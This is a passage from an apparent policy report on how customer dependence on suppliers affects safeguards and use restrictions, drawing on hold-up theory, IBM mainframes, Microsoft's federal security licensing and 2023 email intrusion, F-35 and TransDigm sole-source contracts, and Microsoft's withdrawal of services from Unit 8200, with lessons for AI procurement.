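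However, the loosened promises were the company's own. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that won an agency's business by promising frequent security testing and then asked for more time. With a use restriction, the customer wants to loosen the terms, so Guasch's results don't carry over directly. Some renegotiations also had causes other than hold-up. An economic crisis can make the original terms unworkable for both sides, and a company may bid too low because it expects to renegotiate.

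### Quality that a contract cannot specify

A supplier can also lower quality without renegotiating the contract. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained how in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), with private prisons as their main example. A government can specify the size of the cells and the number of guards, but it is much harder to specify how well a guard should judge when to use force.

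Suppose a private contractor puts effort worth 3 into working out how to run a prison with cheaper, less experienced guards. The change saves 5 but leads to more violence, which does harm worth 4. The contractor keeps the whole saving, so it gains 2 after subtracting its effort. After subtracting the harm, the change is worth only 1 to society, less than the effort it took to find.

The government can't solve this by bargaining once the contractor has found the saving. By then the effort can't be recovered, and the saving of 5 is larger than the harm of 4, so the government wouldn't offer enough to stop the change. The waste came from the contractor's incentive to look for such savings.

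A public prison manager has a weaker incentive because changing how the prison runs requires the government's approval. The government would take the harm into account, and the manager could hope for only part of the remaining 1, which isn't worth an effort of 3.

But the same public manager has less reason to look for improvements. Suppose a better training scheme would be worth 8 and take an effort of 3 to develop. A private contractor might negotiate a payment of 4 and go ahead. The public manager might expect only 2, because the government could replace the manager and keep the idea, and so do nothing.

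Private contracting is most dangerous where cost cuts can do a lot of damage that the contract doesn't cover and improvements matter less. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny thought this made a reasonably strong case against private prisons, mainly because of violence and the quality of the guards.

Later evidence from US defence purchasing fits part of the argument. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* uses a rule that requires agencies to publicise contract opportunities on one side of a sharp cutoff but not the other. The study found that attracting more bidders lowered the prices of contracts when they were awarded but made cost overruns and delays worse. The match with the prison theory isn't perfect, because a delivery date is much easier to specify in a contract than good judgement.

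The result also weakens the common argument that competition before signing protects customers from lock-in. Competition can determine who wins the contract and at what price, but the winner may make up for a low bid by doing a worse job. An agency that pays a developer one dollar for its model can't infer from that price how carefully the developer will maintain it.

A supplier that wants future business has reason to resist such cuts, and A. O. Smith's long relationship with General Motors suggests that this incentive can work. Klein and colleagues describe how a customer can strengthen it by paying more than the lowest price the supplier would accept. If a developer could save 30 by neglecting security, but earns an extra 10 a year as long as the customer is satisfied, it should maintain security when it expects more than three further years of business. The required premium rises when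 neglect is harder to detect. The incentive also weakens when little future business remains.

Embedding interferes with this remedy, because a customer that has to stay pays the extra 10 a year even if the developer neglects security. The prison argument doesn't require lock-in, but lock-in removes one restraint on the supplier.

With use restrictions, the agency is in the prison contractor's position, because it benefits from a looser reading while residents bear the harm. If a contract bans tracking people who are not under investigation, officials might gradually open investigations more readily, so that the ban protects fewer people. The wording would stay the same, and neither party would have to exploit the other's dependence to force new terms.

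### Laboratory tests

*Contracts as Reference Points* (2011), by Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder, reports a laboratory experiment on whether vague contract terms lead to worse conduct. In the laboratory, the researchers could set what each side stood to gain by behaving badly, which can rarely be observed in real contracts.

Participants acted as buyers and sellers. Some contracts fixed the price, while others allowed a range. After signing, both sides learned whether the seller's costs were high or low. Under a flexible contract, the buyer then chose a price within the range. The seller could deliver normal or lower quality. Lower quality cost the seller a little and the buyer much more, so a purely self-interested seller would never choose it.

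Sellers chose low quality more often under the flexible contracts. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder tested the explanation that a contract shapes what people feel entitled to. A seller who has agreed to a price between 50 and 90 may hope for 90 and resent getting 60, while a seller who agreed to exactly 60 has little reason to resent it. Flexibility also had the benefit of letting the two sides trade when high costs would have made a fixed price unworkable.

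This result is about how the parties behave, so it bears on safeguards more directly than the price of car bodies does. If a use restriction can plausibly be read strictly or loosely, the developer may expect the strictest reading and the agency the loosest. The side that loses the argument may then do only what the contract requires, for example by answering questions slowly or keeping poor records. A precise restriction gives both sides less to resent, but it may block a use that neither would have objected to.

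In *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?* (2011), Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz tested experimentally whether a contract can protect an investment when the parties are free to renegotiate the contract. One participant could make an investment that directly benefited the other. Standard theory predicts that a contract is useless in this situation because both sides know they will bargain again after the investment.

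Hoppe and Schmitz found that option contracts, which give one side the right to trade on terms agreed in advance, increased investment even when the participants could renegotiate. One possible reason is that people treat the original terms as a standard of fairness and are reluctant to depart from them. A developer's spending on safety is a similar investment, since much of the benefit goes to the customer. An agreement signed before the institution depends on the model may therefore protect that spending better than pure hold-up theory predicts, even if both sides know they could reopen it.

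In both experiments, individuals played for modest sums, and no residents or prisoners stood to suffer from the outcome. Participants who felt bound by the original terms also had no minister demanding that they accept new ones.

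## Computer suppliers and the US government: IBM mainframes and Microsoft security

In the 1960s and 1970s, US government agencies wrote a great many programs for mainframes, the large computers that handled payrolls and benefit payments. Those programs often couldn't run on another maker's machine without being rewritten. From 2021, many agencies came to rely on Microsoft for security as well as email and office software. The mainframe purchases show how strongly an installed system affected the next choice of supplier, and the Microsoft case shows what happened to a safeguard that protected customers.

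### Staying with the same mainframe supplier

Greenstein (1990), in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, compared government inventories of computers from 1972 to 1983 and counted each machine new to an office as a purchase. This gave him 2,282 ordinary commercial systems, which he could compare with surveys of private companies doing similar work.

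A federal office with one supplier's systems tended to buy from that supplier again, but IBM kept surprisingly few of its federal customers. About 90% of its private customers stayed with it, compared with 56% of the federal offices that had only IBM systems. Many people in federal computing blamed Congressman Jack Brooks because they believed his committee delayed purchases from IBM whenever it could.

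To test this, Greenstein used a statistical model that gives each supplier a score at each office. The score depends on what the office already owns and what it needs, and the chance that a supplier wins is

exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all five suppliers

He estimated the scores from 559 purchases. Suppose the five suppliers are otherwise evenly matched, each with a 20% chance of winning the next sale. By his estimates, a supplier other than IBM has about a 73% chance if the office already has one of its systems, installed two and a half years ago. If the installed system is an IBM 360 or 370, the main IBM families of the period, IBM's chance is about 67%. If it is an older IBM machine, IBM's chance is only about 16%, no better than if it had never sold the office a computer.

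IBM's older machines, such as the 1400 series of the early 1960s, were largely incompatible with its newer ones. An office that owned one faced a difficult conversion whichever brand it bought next, so it had little reason to favour IBM. Political bias may have played a part, but it can't easily explain why IBM did well at offices with newer machines. An AI developer that retires a model and makes its customers retest everything similarly gives them less reason to stay.

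Greenstein also found that once an office had any computers from a supplier, the amount it had invested in them hardly affected whether it bought from that supplier again. One possible reason is that most of the switching cost came from setting up an operating system and training staff, which small and large offices both have to do. But he warned that repeat purchases don't prove lock-in, since an office may buy the same brand again because it likes the computers.

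### What agencies counted when they switched

GAO (1980), the audit office of Congress, examined six purchases in which an agency had switched to a different computer maker. It compared the switching costs the agencies considered when choosing a supplier with the actual costs, or with the latest estimate if a conversion was unfinished.

| Switching cost, six purchases together | Considered in the choice | Actual or latest estimate |
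|---|---|---|
| Converting programs | $2.1 million | $24.1 million |
| Running old and new computers together | $0.1 million | $20.0 million |
| Preparing the site and installing | $2.5 million | $6.7 million |
| Training | $1.2 million | $5.4 million |
| Total | $6.0 million | $56.2 million |

Some costs were missing because nobody had counted them. Every agency included tuition fees for training, for example, but none included the salaries of the staff who attended. Other costs were badly estimated. A Department of Energy research centre estimated the cost of converting its programs from 18 of about 1,000, chosen because suppliers could use them to demonstrate their machines. These were probably tidier than the rest. The centre's estimate was $366,424, and it later put the figure at $3.4 million.

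GAO concluded that the existing supplier would have won two of the six contracts if the agencies had counted properly. In a third case, the Veterans Administration could have saved more than $2.5 million by keeping its old computer until a new system was ready.

A customer's bargaining position depends on the switching cost it expects. An agency that thinks leaving will cost $1 million can threaten to leave and mean it, even if the true cost is $8 million. The error makes the agency less locked in than the true cost warrants, but if it leaves, it will pay more than it expected. In 2026, the Pentagon's contractors made the opposite mistake by overestimating how long it would take to replace Claude.

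GAO wanted agencies to include all these costs when comparing bids. *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* (Cabral and Greenstein, 1990) showed that this can be a mistake, because it lets the existing supplier charge more. Suppose a computer costs the existing supplier $100,000 to provide and a rival $110,000, and moving to the rival would cost the agency $30,000. If the agency counts the switching cost, the existing supplier can charge almost $140,000 and still win. If the agency ignores it, the existing supplier has to bid just under $110,000 to win.

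The result changes if the existing supplier is the more expensive one. If the agency must ignore switching costs, the rival wins at about $110,000 and the agency spends another $30,000 on switching. If it had counted them, it could have kept its existing supplier for about $130,000. In this example, ignoring switching costs saves about $30,000 at an agency that already uses the cheaper supplier and loses about $10,000 at one that uses the more expensive supplier. The policy therefore saves the government money overall if more than a quarter of agencies already use the cheaper supplier.

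This policy works only if the existing supplier believes that the government will follow it. In the 1970s, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, could choose the winner of a large contract without bearing the disruption of a switch. It could therefore threaten to switch suppliers even when the agency using the computer might not have done so. After the debate over conversion costs, the GSA began to estimate these costs and typically added them to incompatible suppliers' bids.

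Agencies could also reduce switching costs themselves. *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors* (Greenstein, 1997) described how buyers with foresight changed their programming practices years before they had to choose another computer. In an earlier article on the same agencies, Greenstein concluded that lock-in had decided several well-documented purchases, but that it was unclear how many others it had affected.

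### Microsoft's free upgrades

None of the mainframe studies measured whether suppliers treated dependent customers worse. The Microsoft case has more to offer on this point.

In 2020, many federal employees used a Microsoft licence called G3, which covered Windows and programs such as Word and Outlook. The company's advanced security tools came only with the G5 licence. Its list price was nearly 60% higher, according to a 2024 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Agencies had resisted buying the G5 for years, partly because they already bought some of the same protection from other companies.

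Late in 2020, investigators discovered the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers used a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from federal agencies. Members of Congress asked why basic security cost extra. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied that Microsoft was a for-profit company. Microsoft then offered agencies a free year of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating attacks, but fewer accepted than the company had hoped.

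The White House wanted the advanced tools included in the licences that agencies already had. An executive told ProPublica that giving them away permanently was out of the question. Microsoft instead offered the G5 security tools free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them. At a White House meeting in August 2021, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services.

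The consultants made this offer much harder to give up than the Advanced Audit trial. They worked at desks inside the agencies, connected the tools to federal networks and trained the staff. Former Microsoft salespeople told ProPublica that the company expected agencies to keep the upgrades because removing them would take so much work. They said one vice president asked for forecasts of which customers would start paying. The salespeople also encouraged agencies to drop competing security products as redundant. An agency that did so would have had to buy and install replacements before it could leave.

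According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for the G5 at renewal in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same. At list prices, an agency that had been paying $100 for a G3 licence would now pay almost $160.

Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, said the company had responded to an urgent government request and had no guarantee that anyone would buy. He said agencies were free to use other suppliers and kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several suppliers and the upgrade was crucial to its security goals.

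These explanations are compatible with lock-in because, as with the mainframes, a customer may stay because it likes the product, because leaving is expensive, or both. Much of the evidence that Microsoft intended to lock agencies in comes from former employees, one of whom now works for a competitor, but eight of them spoke to ProPublica and the forecasts support their account. This looks like a clear case of the "invest then harvest" pattern.

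Microsoft's gain was financial, though. The agencies received better security tools than they had before and paid more to keep them. Procurement lawyers still objected that the free services let Microsoft avoid competitive bidding, and one thought the services might break the rules against gifts from contractors. Microsoft said it had complied with the law. ProPublica also reported that the Federal Trade Commission later began looking into how Microsoft bundles office software with security and cloud services.

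### The 2023 email intrusion

In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They accessed the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The official report is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and outside experts that investigated major security failures.

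Exchange Online admits a user who presents a token, a digital pass signed with one of Microsoft's secret keys. The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, so they could sign their own tokens. Microsoft had meant to retire this key in March 2021. The key was also supposed to work only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for organisations' accounts too. When the Board finished its work, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

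Microsoft used to replace its consumer keys by hand, at long intervals. It stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the procedure, before it had built a system to replace keys automatically or alert staff when keys were too old. The Board found that other large cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack.

The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and concluded that the company had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, but soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation. Microsoft corrected it only in March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material", but the Board disagreed because customers needed the facts to judge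 their own risk.

Microsoft cooperated fully with the review and later promised to put security "above all else". Joyce, a member of the review board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that the company had made a significant effort to improve its basic security.

### Paying extra for logs

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert, which they called Big Yellow Taxi, that searched a log of mailbox access for unusual activity. The alert went off in June 2023, and the department contacted Microsoft. Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for premium logging, and the department had it because it had bought the G5 licence.

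The State Department depended heavily on Microsoft's email and still monitored it closely, perhaps because it had so much to lose. This fits poorly with the idea that locked-in customers stop checking their supplier. Burnat and Davidson's model treats monitoring as something the customer pays for, but doesn't consider that the supplier might set the price. Microsoft could charge customers for the evidence of its own failures, so an agency that wouldn't pay had fewer ways to notice an intruder, however carefully its staff worked.

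Critics argued that customers shouldn't have to pay extra for logs that could reveal an attack. Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on July 11, 2023. Eight days later, CISA (2023), the federal cybersecurity agency, announced that Microsoft would provide more logs to federal and commercial customers at no extra charge from September. Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* points out that logs don't prevent attacks but help investigators understand them. The State Department's alert shows that logs can also reveal an attack while it is still under way.

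The change took time and had limits. Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that analyses the company, noted that Microsoft wasn't making all log data free for every business customer. Federal agencies first tested the expanded logs in a pilot of about six months. In early 2024, CISA announced that every agency using Microsoft's audit service would receive them regardless of licence, and that Microsoft would keep log records for 180 days by default instead of 90. The log that the State Department's alert relied on is now part of the standard service.

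### Whether lock-in lowered the safeguard

This case doesn't show a safeguard weakening over time, since there is no sign that agencies on the cheaper licence once had the mailbox log and then lost it. Microsoft decided which logs counted as basic security and left a useful one out of the basic product. Customers who depended on its email had little power to change that. An agency that disagreed could pay for the G5 licence, go without the log or begin the enormous job of moving its email elsewhere.

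The signing keys are a better candidate, because Microsoft stopped replacing them in 2021 and its existing customers became less safe. However, the Board traced that decision to an outage and poor priorities. It didn't examine whether Microsoft took the risk because its customers were unlikely to leave. Other cloud companies had better controls even though their customers would also find it hard to move, so lock-in clearly doesn't force a supplier to neglect security. It may still allow a supplier to do so without losing much business.

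An earlier failure had almost the opposite cause, because Microsoft neglected a safeguard while competing for new business. ProPublica reported that a Microsoft engineer had warned for years about the flaw that the SolarWinds hackers later used. Product leaders dismissed the warnings because they feared admitting the problem would hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a huge federal cloud contract.

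The strongest evidence that dependence mattered is what customers did afterwards. In May 2024, Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt complained that the Defense Department was increasing its reliance on Microsoft instead of using several suppliers. Faehl rejected the suggestion that using Microsoft's products put customers at greater risk. Whoever was right about the risk, one of Microsoft's largest customers had stayed after a severe public failure. This is roughly how we would expect a locked-in customer to behave, since it tolerates a larger loss before it leaves.

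Competition therefore doesn't seem to have restored the logs. The Board's review can't explain the decision either, because the government announced the review on August 11, 2023, more than three weeks after Microsoft agreed to the change. In 2024, the Board recommended free basic logging for the whole cloud industry.

Public exposure of the intrusion and official pressure probably worked together. CISA's director said that her agency had been working with Microsoft on the logs for about a year before the announcement. Its staff had already identified the logs that mattered, so they had a specific request ready when the intrusion became public. Pressure alone had achieved less in 2021, when the White House asked for the advanced security tools and got a free trial, but that request was far more expensive, so the comparison is rough. Still, the speed of the decision in July 2023 suggests that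 embarrassment was a major factor.

The review helped correct the public record, since Microsoft fixed its mistaken explanation only after the Board kept asking. But the Board could only recommend changes to Microsoft's security culture, not require them.

### AI for a dollar

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made deals with federal agencies for a dollar or less, which looked much like Microsoft's offer. The deals came under OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates software deals for the whole government. At that price, the developers were clearly not trying to make money from the first contract.

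The AI offers should create less lock-in by themselves. Microsoft had almost no competition because it was upgrading software that agencies already used every day. Three AI developers made their offers within the same month, so an agency could try all three for a few dollars. Microsoft's experience also suggests that a low price isn't enough. Few agencies took up the free Advanced Audit trial, and the later offer succeeded with the help of consultants who embedded the tools.

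An agency that wants to be able to leave its vendor should therefore care more about who connects the model to its files and trains its staff than about the opening price. If the developer or an integrator does this work for free, the agency may find at renewal that leaving is expensive, even though the contract is cheap. It could still use a second model for part of the work, as many companies do. Microsoft's customers could no longer easily use a second supplier once they had cancelled their other security products.

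The introductory price does not fix the cost of renewal, so an agency would do best to agree on a renewal price or a cap before it embeds the model. A draft federal clause on AI would also help by requiring portability.

Renewal could also affect use restrictions. Raising the price from a dollar to something like the commercial rate would give the two sides a substantial sum to bargain over. The agency might accept the higher price only if the developer loosens its usage policy, or the developer might accept a smaller increase to keep the policy unchanged.

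## Weapons programmes tied to one supplier: the F-35 and sole-source spare parts

Although an agency can move its email from Microsoft to another supplier at great expense, an air force with several hundred fighters of one type can't replace them for decades. Throughout that time it needs repairs, spare parts and software, and it can invite other companies to bid for the work only if it has the drawings, manuals and code they would need.

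The most expensive example is the F-35, which Lockheed Martin builds. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the US military flies more than 800 of them and plans to buy about 1,700 more. Keeping them running until 2088 will cost an estimated $1.6 trillion.

### What the government did not acquire

The Pentagon awarded the F-35 contract in 2001 under an approach called Total System Performance Responsibility. It put the winning company in charge of the aircraft for its whole life, with little government oversight. *Has the Pentagon Learned from the F-35 Debacle*, published by the watchdog group POGO, says that officials deliberately left out the technical data, in line with this policy.

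GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) examined the consequences at bases and repair depots. The contractor owned the database that held part numbers. All 14 bases that answered GAO's question relied on contractors for part numbers to some extent, and three always had to ask for them. Mechanics couldn't make simple repairs that they had made on other fighters, because the F-35's manuals didn't cover them. During one deployment, a manufacturer's representative had to fly to a ship by helicopter to fix an ejection seat. The government also lacked the source code, so military programmers who maintained other aircraft's software couldn't work on the F-35's.

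Even in the military's own depots, the contractor managed the work, while the government provided the buildings and workers. In March 2023, 73% of F-35 components still went back to their manufacturers for repair, although the military depots were generally faster.

Part of the problem was obtaining data the government already had a right to. Eric Fick, who then ran the F-35 programme, said that delivering the data would cost about half a billion dollars, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants $500M to get data to manage F-35 parts*. Lockheed said it provided all the data rights its contract required. Both statements can be true, because a contract can grant rights to data without requiring the supplier to deliver it at no extra charge. An agency with a right to its AI test records could face the same problem if the records stay on the developer's servers.

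Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, later called the original decision "a serious mistake" that had created a "perpetual monopoly", according to the transcript in Defense Writers Group's *Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (2023). He had also told Janes, a defence publication, that the policy gave the contractor poor incentives and so achieved the opposite of its aim.

### Readiness and weaker targets

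The F-35's readiness has fallen well below what the military wants.

| Share of time US F-35s were able to fly | Fiscal year 2021 | Fiscal year 2025 | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of their missions | 67% | 44% | 80% |
| All of their missions | 38% | 25% | 65% |

GAO lists the missing data as one of several causes of this decline and doesn't estimate its share. The programme office blames years of spending too little on spare parts and repair capacity. In 2025, the office also accepted new aircraft that couldn't fly missions because their software was late.

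The bonuses in Lockheed's maintenance contracts better show what the government could no longer insist on. Between 2021 and 2023, the target for one measure of parts supply rose from 80% to 82%. Lockheed reached only 76% in the last quarter of 2023, and the 2024 contract lowered the target to 77%. Programme officials told GAO that the 2024 bonus was meant to keep Lockheed engaged in negotiations for the next contract, and that the company had a lot of leverage.

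The 2024 contract also dropped the bonus for aircraft that were ready for all their missions. Officials had a reasonable argument for that change, since readiness also depends on the military's own mechanics, while Lockheed has more control over the supply of parts. That argument doesn't explain the lower supply target. The current contract, which runs to 2028, pays some bonus even if 38% of the aircraft can't perform all their missions for lack of parts, although the programme's own goal is 15%.

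Here a safeguard that protected the customer eroded, which fits the prediction that a locked-in customer will put up with a larger loss. In December 2025, the Defense Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, recommended adding measures that matched the military's requirements, or getting each service to waive those requirements. The department refused, partly because it couldn't change the contract without lengthy negotiations.

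By June 2026, the programme office had a recovery plan that called for $13.7 billion in extra spending by 2031. GAO found that the plan addressed every major problem GAO had previously identified except access to technical data. GAO had recommended a strategy for acquiring that data in 2014. The programme published one in July 2025, but GAO still doesn't consider the recommendation fully implemented.

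### TransDigm's spare parts

TransDigm buys companies that make specialised aircraft parts, many of which have no other manufacturer. The Inspector General examined TransDigm's prices in *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) and *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021).

| | 2019 audit | 2021 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the contracts | January 2015 to January 2017 | January 2017 to June 2019 |
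| Contracts examined | 113 | 153 |
| Parts examined | 47 | 107 |
| Parts that only TransDigm made | 39 | 94 |
| Parts with excess profit | 46 | 105 |
| Total excess profit | $16.1 million | At least $20.8 million |
| Refusals to give buyers cost data | 15 of 16 requests | 24 of 26 parts |

The auditors counted any profit above 15% of cost as excess. In the 2019 audit, TransDigm's profit on the overpriced contracts ranged from 17% to 4,451%.

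TransDigm could refuse to share its costs because the law required certified cost data only for contracts above $750,000, a threshold that rose to $2 million in July 2018. Below the threshold, a government buyer could ask for the data but couldn't require it. The military usually bought the parts in small batches, and more than 95% of its contracts with TransDigm were under the threshold. If the company refused, the buyer could pay the price or leave an aircraft without the part.

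Buyers then used weaker checks, most often comparing the price with what the government had paid before. If the $100 part had sold for $600 the previous year, a new price of $610 would look reasonable, though nearly all the excess was already in the old price. Competition sometimes failed too, because the rival bidders planned to buy the part from TransDigm and resell it.

Cost data didn't always prevent excess profits. In the 2019 audit, the only contract with a reasonable profit was the only one for which the buyer had used cost data. But in the 2021 audit, the two parts for which TransDigm gave buyers some data still had excess profits of 202% and 33%. The auditors later obtained more detailed figures for almost every contract. As in Burnat and Davidson's model, independent auditors could see information the customer couldn't, but the military had already paid by then.

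The 2021 audit also compared prices before and after TransDigm bought the companies that made the parts. Of 46 parts with enough purchase history, 44 became more expensive at the next purchase. The price of one battery charger rose about 2% a year under the previous owner, then 60% in the year TransDigm took over. The auditors didn't adjust for changes in the cost of materials, but those changes alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase. The military presumably needed the charger just as much before the takeover, but the previous owner hadn't used that dependence to raise the price so sharply. An AI developer's restraint towards locked-in customers could similarly change with its owners or managers.

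### TransDigm's defence

TransDigm's chief executive, Kevin Stein, responded to the auditors at a congressional hearing, saying in *Statement of Dr. Kevin Stein* (2022) that the company had broken no rules. He argued that the 15% standard came from a different type of contract, in which the government bears the risk of higher costs, whereas TransDigm sold at fixed prices and bore that risk itself. He also complained that the auditors had left out nearly $10 million in taxes and interest, and that the military paid on average 25% less than the price of equivalent commercial parts.

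The objection to the 15% standard is fair, and the Inspector General said that the standard shouldn't serve as a general limit on profits. But counting the taxes and interest would still leave about $11 million of excess profit in the 2021 audit, and a few percentage points make no difference to a profit of several thousand percent. The commercial discount is a weak defence if airlines have no other supplier either. Stein argued that buyers could compare TransDigm's parts with similar ones on other aircraft. That may help buyers judge the price, but they still can't refuse it if the similar parts don't fit their aircraft.

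TransDigm repaid the $16.1 million from the 2019 audit, Inside Defense reported. At the 2022 U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the committee's chair said that TransDigm had paid the money back but not changed its behaviour. The new audit was poor evidence that the company hadn't changed, because the contracts it covered dated from before the repayment. Public pressure recovered money, but the audits can't show whether it restrained later prices.

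Congress also amended the law to tell buyers not to judge a price solely by what the government had paid before, according to the legislative history on Wifcon, a website about federal contracting. The amendment also required the Pentagon to report companies that repeatedly refused to provide data and won contracts anyway, so its drafters evidently expected some companies to keep doing so. The Department of Defense (2022) wrote the new law into its purchasing rules in October 2022, more than three and a half years after the first audit.

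### Remedies for dependence on one supplier

Data-rights clauses are the oldest remedy. US law gives the military unlimited rights to the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, but excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data". Some repairs require that excluded data, so the military and its suppliers disagree about what the law covers. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) examined five weapons programmes, chosen because they had known problems with data rights, and found that all five depended on a single supplier for some maintenance.

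The Stryker, an army combat vehicle, is the most useful of the five because the Army bought parts of it on different terms. The Army tried for years to get full data rights for the basic vehicle and failed. In 2024, it awarded the manufacturer a five-year support contract worth about $534 million without competition. When the Army wanted a new gun system for the vehicle, it held a competition and favoured bidders that offered more data rights. It got a complete set of technical data for the gun and its connection to the vehicle. The vehicle and the gun differ in other ways, but the contrast supports asking for data rights while suppliers are still competing.

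The Navy had some success much later with its F/A-18 fighter, when it bought a full set of technical data along with the last aircraft produced, though the manufacturer kept the first right to do some of the work. Customers also have to check the data that suppliers deliver. The F/A-18 office rejected about 80% of deliveries because the contractor had put the wrong legal markings on them. An incorrect marking that went unnoticed could have stopped the Navy from sharing data it had a right to share.

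A modular open system divides a weapon into parts with standard connections, so another company can replace one part without redesigning the rest. Since 2019, US law has required major new weapons programmes to use this approach where practicable. Kendall promised modular design and government ownership of the necessary data for the Air Force's next fighter. Andrew Hunter, then the Air Force's head of purchasing, said the aim was "to have the government be in charge", according to Inside Defense's *Lessons learned from F-35*. The new fighter is still in development, so nobody knows whether these terms will hold once the Air Force depends on it. GAO concluded in January 2025 that the Pentagon needed to plan better to benefit from modular systems.

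Right-to-repair proposals would give the military a legal right to repair information, so that each programme would not have to negotiate for it. In 2025, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Tim Sheehy introduced a bill to require contractors to provide fair access to parts, tools and information. Both chambers put repair provisions in their versions of the annual defence bill, but Congress removed them from the final act that December, so the proposal has not been tested in practice.

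### Control over how a weapon is used

Lockheed and TransDigm gained from high prices and control over repairs, and neither tried to restrict the military's missions. Their record supports the prediction that safeguards that protect the customer weaken under lock-in. It can't show what happens to restrictions on how the customer uses a product, because a parts maker has little to gain from forbidding a mission.

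Governments keep some control over how the weapons they sell abroad are used. Under the US Arms Export Control Act, foreign buyers may use American weapons only for certain purposes, such as internal security and legitimate self-defence, and need permission to transfer them to others. The US government interprets these conditions and can enforce them by stopping deliveries, including the spare parts that keep aircraft flying. The buyer's dependence strengthens this threat, as simple hold-up theory predicts. An AI developer has less power once its model runs on a customer's network, because the model needs no spare parts.

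A supplier can also depend on its customer. In 1974, Turkey used American weapons to invade Cyprus, and Congress stopped arms deliveries the following February. Turkey needed American equipment, but the United States also needed its bases in Turkey, and the Turkish government shut down American operations there that summer. Congress lifted the embargo in 1978, while Turkish troops were still in Cyprus.

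Switzerland enforced a condition on resale more firmly in 2022, when it refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft guns to Ukraine. The German company Rheinmetall then set up its own production line. The restriction held, but Germany could get around it because ammunition is much easier to replace than a fighter jet.

In both cases the seller's government set the condition and could refuse export licences. No American arms company appears to have kept a similar say over how the US military uses a weapon, so Anthropic had little precedent when it tried to do this with Claude.

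## Microsoft's withdrawal of cloud services from an Israeli military unit

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it supplied to Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit. Microsoft had found evidence that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of civilians, which the company's terms forbid. The unit had been building part of its work around Microsoft's cloud for more than three years, so Microsoft was enforcing a use restriction against a state customer that already relied on it.

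### How the unit came to use Azure

Microsoft rents out storage and computing power in its data centres through its Azure platform. In late 2021, Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle. According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, Sariel won Nadella's support for a separate, customised area within Azure.

+972 Magazine investigated the project with the Guardian and a Hebrew-language outlet, and published its account as *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Before the project, the unit could store on its own servers the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it regarded as suspects. With Azure, it could keep the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources said the unit used the recordings to plan air strikes and to find grounds for arrests.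 Several also said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

By some measures the unit became closely tied to Microsoft. Engineers from the unit and the company worked together daily, and the unit told Microsoft that it meant to move up to 70% of its data to Azure. Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from IHRB, a research group on business and human rights, cites an estimate that Microsoft gave Israeli intelligence units 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war, or about ten people's work for a year. One intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that the archive wasn't leaving Azure "anytime soon".

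But the unit had alternatives. One source said that buying its own servers would have been much cheaper, and the Israeli army already stored some data with Amazon. The government also had reason to prepare, because in 2022, three years before the unit lost access, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that European human rights laws might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

Microsoft disputes part of this history. It says that Nadella attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, that the relationship concerned cybersecurity, and that it didn't know the unit was storing civilians' calls. An intelligence source thought Microsoft's Israeli managers could easily have guessed, because the unit told them it had run out of space for audio files.

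### Two reviews with different results

Microsoft reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products twice in 2025.

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Result announced | May 15 | September 25 |
| Main question | Did the military use Azure and AI to target or harm people in Gaza? | Did a unit use Azure to store calls from mass surveillance? |
| Outside firm | Not named | Covington & Burling, a law firm |
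| Evidence | Interviews with dozens of employees, and documents | Financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages |
| Result | No evidence of harm or of broken terms | Evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report |

Microsoft (2025) said it had ordered the first review because of concerns among employees and the public. Fortune noted that the company didn't publish the outside firm's report. The result didn't settle the matter inside Microsoft. At the company's annual conference that month, an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech to accuse Microsoft of helping to kill Palestinians. In July, 60 investors asked the company to examine how it monitored customers who misused its AI.

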